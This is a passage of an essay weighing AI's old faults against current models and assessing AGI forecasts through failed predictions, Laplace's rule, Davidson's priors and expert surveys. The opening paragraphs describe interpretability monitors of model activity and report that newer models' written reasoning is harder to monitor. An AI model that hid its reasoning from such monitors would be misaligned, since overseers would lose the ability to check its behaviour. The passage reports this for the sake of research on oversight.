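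Partial readings are more practical. One tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much the model's output would change if each number in a middle layer changed slightly. It averages these measurements over many positions in many texts to get a fixed way to translate the layer's activity into words. If someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens might show "spider" in a middle layer even though the model prints only "eight". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest data and detects these intermediate steps more reliably. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against bad behaviour.

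The need for such tools is growing because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into words. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So far, technical advances have taken AI further from expert systems' ability to show their reasoning.

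### A verdict on each fault

Machine learning has helped most with the faults that came directly from writing rules by hand, and least with recognizing problems beyond a system's competence and retaining information from previous uses.

| Fault | Verdict | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Cured for knowledge that people have published | Someone still has to supply what only a particular workplace knows |
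| Lack of common sense | Reduced | Weak judgement on open-ended work that no program can check |
| Brittleness | Reduced, and present in a new form | Rare failures that are hard to predict and can affect every copy at once |
| Weak handling of uncertainty | Present in a new form | Confident guesses, which one leading model mostly avoids |
| Inability to learn | Cured in training, still present in use | Notes that help only while the software keeps them |
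| Cost of upkeep | Reduced for customers | No direct way to correct a single error |

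## How much optimism the advances justify after past failed forecasts

Every forecast that human-level AI would arrive before the 2020s was wrong. The forecasters often had better tools than their predecessors and expected still better ones. Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which John Pierce of Bell Labs described the limits of the AI programs of the day. John McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was "static" and took computers "as they are today". Marvin Minsky then offered some bets on what a computer could do with the right program. Pierce replied that these were nice bets, but asked how long he would have to wait.

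McCarthy was right that computers would improve, but his hopes for AI were still unrealistic. According to Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Anyone who argues today that better tools improve the prospects for artificial general intelligence has to explain why that argument deserves more trust now than it did then.

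### Which failures count

A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, treats the whole history of AI as one class. She describes a cycle of "springs", when bold predictions attract funding, and "winters", when disappointment reduces it. Her springs include the 1960s, the early 1980s and the period since about 2010.

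Investment in AI during the 1980s fits this pattern, but the decade is a poor example of a failed attempt at AGI. Muehlhauser puts the peak of hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. Few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that, and the three individual forecasts he found from 1971 to 1992 had little to do with the boom in expert systems. Even the excited press coverage of that boom was mostly about narrow programs. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but was mostly about how hard it was to get simple programs to work.

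Some projects, such as Cyc and Japan's Fifth Generation, had broader aims. But the collapse of the expert-systems market is better evidence about how long investors stay patient than about how hard AGI is to build.

Forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s belong in the reference class, though some of the most famous are less damning than they look. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of work, including some problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

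A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI gives a better idea of what the field believed. Computers with adult human intelligence were expected within 20 years by 27 per cent, in 20 to 50 years by 32 per cent, and in more than 50 years by 42 per cent. The first group was wrong, and so was the second unless the systems of 2022 count as matching an adult. Even near the height of the hype, the largest group gave a forecast that has not been proved wrong.

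### How good the forecasters were

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction, and the forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern.

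Armstrong and colleagues were not surprised, because research on expert judgement shows that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but nobody who forecasts AGI has ever had that kind of feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also say that managers can schedule "grind" but not "insight". Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was then unproved.

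Forecasters did better when they had a trend to follow. Nine volunteers checked 172 statements that Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 about the world of 2009, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive, since many of the statements were specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's reviews of his own record, in one of which he counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct.

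The sample of dated forecasts is weak because it may draw too heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts in a related collection and found that about 70 per cent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The habit of predicting AI in about 20 years may be typical of these people rather than of experts in general.

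The record of failure is also lopsided because, until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can fail. A forecast of AGI for 2200 can't fail yet, as one for 1990 has, even if the forecaster badly misjudged the difficulty. A page on AGI scepticism on the discussion forum LessWrong quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubts that AGI will come in the next couple of centuries, and Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues (2012), who call it a matter of faith to expect AGI within a century. These sceptics had no more feedback than the optimists did, so the findings of Armstrong and colleagues are a reason to be less certain of any date, including late ones.

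### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI's optimists kept making the same mistake. In a 1965 report that compared AI to alchemy, he described a pattern of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He later called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research moves along a continuum with true AI at the end, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

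Dreyfus had no background in AI, but his report has held up well. Armstrong and colleagues call it astoundingly prescient about how much trouble computers would have with context and ambiguous language. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find it weak, concluded that it was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Both also think he overstated his case. Dreyfus suggested that computers might be close to their limits and that the long-term answer lay in non-digital machines. Digital computers now cope well with ambiguous language, so the problems he identified came from the programs of the 1960s rather than the machines they ran on.

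Mitchell lists four fallacies, the first of which is the first-step fallacy. The second is the assumption that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines. Chess turned out to be far easier to automate than walking down a crowded pavement. The third is "wishful mnemonics", Drew McDermott's phrase for naming a program after the ability its author hopes it has. Mitchell extends this to the names of tests, since a program may beat people at a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, without being able to comprehend what it reads. The fourth is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't depend on having a body. Like Dreyfus, she regards common sense as the obstacle that stops progress on narrow tasks from adding up to general intelligence.

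The monkey comparison assumes what is in dispute, that the method has a limit short of the goal, as climbing a tree does. A small rocket that rises a few metres is not noticeably closer to the moon than the monkey is, but rockets eventually got there. Early progress alone therefore doesn't show whether a method will succeed. It also has to keep working at larger scales, and scaling laws offer some evidence that language models do so, at least at predicting text.

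Mitchell also described real learning as the ability to use what has been learned in different contexts. The systems she discussed, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, had almost none of this ability. A single model now answers questions in dozens of subjects, writes software and works out the rules of unfamiliar games. This is hard to dismiss as another narrow success, even if models apply what they have learned unevenly. Mitchell's warning about tests applies more clearly to current models, because they still do much worse on messy work than their scores on tidy tasks suggest.

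Her opening example supports a more limited conclusion than she draws. Several companies promised self-driving cars by 2020 and missed that date, but driverless taxis arrived years late and only in some places. The companies had underestimated the problem, but the delay did not show that their approach was a dead end.

### What seventy years of failure imply

How much should the lack of success so far lower anyone's expectations? A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a first answer. Suppose each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *m* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *n* trials is

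n / (m + n + 1)

AI research began in 1956, so if each year without AGI counts as a failure, there have been 70 failures. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12 per cent.

Years may be the wrong thing to count, because far more research happens in a year now than in 1960. Suppose, for illustration, that research inputs have doubled 20 times since the field began and will double ten more times in the next decade. If each doubling is a trial, the chance of achieving artificial general intelligence in that decade is 10/31, or about 32 per cent.

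Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows that Laplace's rule has a serious flaw when applied to AGI. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Since the rule starts out far too optimistic, it remains too optimistic after decades of failure. He replaces it with a family of rules that have four adjustable inputs:

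- the chance of success on the first trial
- how quickly failures lower that chance
- the date when serious attempts began
- what counts as a trial

Davidson chose the first of these by looking at other ambitious projects. For example, he listed 11 major goals that serious scientific fields had set out to achieve, and their median completion time was 75 years. He settled on a chance of 1 in 300 for the first year, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the first-trial chance is 1/N, and failures lower it at the rate he usually assumes, the formula becomes

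n / (N + m + n − 1)

Davidson set out to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036, given 64 years of failure up to 2020. The result depends on N, where 1/N is the chance of success assumed for the first year of research. Laplace's rule sets N at 2, which gives 16/81, or 20 per cent. Setting N at 300 gives 16/379, or 4 per cent.

This low figure comes almost entirely from the initial judgement that AGI is hard, so it favours the sceptics less than it seems to. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure cut the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. With Davidson's starting point, they cut it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A person who always expected AGI to take a long time learns very little from the delay. The failed forecasts are strong evidence only against people who expected quick success, as McCarthy did.

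### Choosing what to count

The fourth input, the definition of a trial, changes the answer a good deal. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 in three ways, each with a low, central and high value for the first-trial chance:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A fixed percentage rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
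| A fixed percentage rise in the compute used for the largest systems | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The estimates rise down the table because the number of researchers and the amount of compute have been growing fast. If each fixed percentage increase in compute counts as a trial, the next 16 years contain many more trials than the average 16 years since 1956. Davidson combined the methods, allowed a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

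The historical record doesn't show whether trials should be counted in years or in compute. Someone who thinks AGI depends on a few deep ideas that arrive at their own pace will count years, while someone who thinks researchers find ideas by running experiments will count compute. But counting compute already assumes that better tools bring AGI closer, so the higher figure it gives isn't independent evidence that they do. It only shows how much optimism the argument from better tools justifies for someone who already accepts it.

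A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's method, goes further and calls the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was. This is too harsh, because Davidson can start from a longer period, for instance by assuming a 10 per cent chance of success in the first 20 years. The result then barely depends on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. The initial judgement is still subjective, as he admits.

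### Adding the evidence from working systems

Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI has come. The only fact his method uses about each year is that AGI did not appear, so it treats 2026 the same as 1986. He acknowledged in 2021 that this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were then nowhere near AGI, but it may now make them too low.

The usual way to add such evidence is to work in odds. A probability of 10/81 is the same as odds of 10 to 71. The rule is

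new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there was a 50 per cent chance of seeing AI as capable as today's if AGI is at most ten years away, and a 10 per cent chance if it is further off. The ratio is 5, which raises the odds from 10:71 to 50:71 and the probability from 12 to 41 per cent.

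The table applies different ratios to three starting points for the next ten years: Davidson's 1 in 300, updated for 70 years of failure, and the two Laplace calculations.

| Starting point | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, first-trial chance of 1 in 300 | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Years, Laplace's rule | 12% | 41% | 74% |
| Doublings of inputs, Laplace's rule | 32% | 70% | 90% |

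The odds in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 18, so a ratio of 20 would outweigh the entire disagreement about what to count and where to start. Evidence from working systems can be this strong because it bears directly on whether the methods work, whereas growth in compute is relevant to AGI only if we assume that more effort brings success.

In this scheme, Dreyfus's objection amounts to a claim that the ratio is close to 1. A monkey is just as likely to climb a tree whether or not a moon landing is near, so the climb is no evidence either way. Optimists think it would be surprising for models to prove famous conjectures if AGI were a century off. Nobody can measure the ratio, but the scheme makes it clear that the two sides disagree about its size.

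A dozen impressive test scores mostly reflect the same models and training methods, so they are not a dozen separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying the odds by 5 for each one would repeat MYCIN's mistake of counting the same fact several times.

### What experts expect

The AAAI, the American association whose 1984 meeting discussed a possible AI winter, surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

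The question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within ten years. The wording also leaves open whether the rapid growth of reinforcement learning since then counts as scaling a current approach or as a new one. The answers predate nearly all the systems that optimists now cite as evidence.

The dates that experts give in surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some published AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked others when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second. Yet machines that could do every task could do every occupation,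 so the second date should be no later than the first. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports another odd result from this survey. The median chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s was 25 per cent, but the median chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5 per cent.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring a commercially available system to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance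 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039.

Multiplying 80 per cent by 25 per cent gives the experts a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039. Laplace's rule, counting years, gives 13/84, or 15 per cent, for the same period. Moving from that figure to the experts' requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, as if four decades of progress since the expert systems had hardly mattered. Starting from Davidson's 1 in 300 requires a ratio of about 7. This rough calculation shows that the experts' forecast is not especially bold.

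Other forecasters expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which it defines as AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a lower bar than AGI. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the predicted date for full automation of coding back by three to five years, and in August 2026 the group brought it slightly forward. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research.

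The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction came true. Benaich grades his own forecasts, and he rated two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

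### The best case for each side

An optimist can accept that past forecasts failed and point out that recent ones have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what people had expected. In December 2024 the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them. Forecasters on one panel expected models to reach a time horizon of about three and a half hours at 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and METR published a figure of just over three hours before the survey closed. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies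 were slightly too optimistic.

Todd has a stake in this, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he includes his own misses, such as giving the mathematics result a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. The result also weakens the distinction between grind and insight. If a company can produce new mathematical ideas by using more computing power, then at least some insight can come from grind, and better tools should help with it.

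Sceptics can point to a different list, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four were wrong, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is a tiny sample of deliberately bold claims, so it doesn't contradict Todd. Both records are consistent with executives promising advances too soon and most other people expecting them too late.

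The sceptics' better argument is that the surprising progress came in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Forecasters underestimated that progress, but they correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, as Todd acknowledges. If AGI requires good judgement on open-ended work and learning on the job, impressive results in mathematics may be only weak evidence that it is near. This updates the first-step fallacy objection, and it is much harder to answer than the version about chess because the gap between such results and those abilities still exists.

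Senator adds that a boom can end without anyone finding out whether AGI was possible. He describes three outcomes: disillusionment, as with expert systems; "realism", in which the technology becomes a useful component of larger systems; and "explosion", in which it meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did. He hopes for something like the second but does not rule out AGI through scaling. Investors who have committed hundreds of billions of dollars could lose patience with a technology that is still improving, but more slowly than they need. That would delay AGI by cutting the budgets on which recent progress has depended, and from the outside it would look much like another AI winter.
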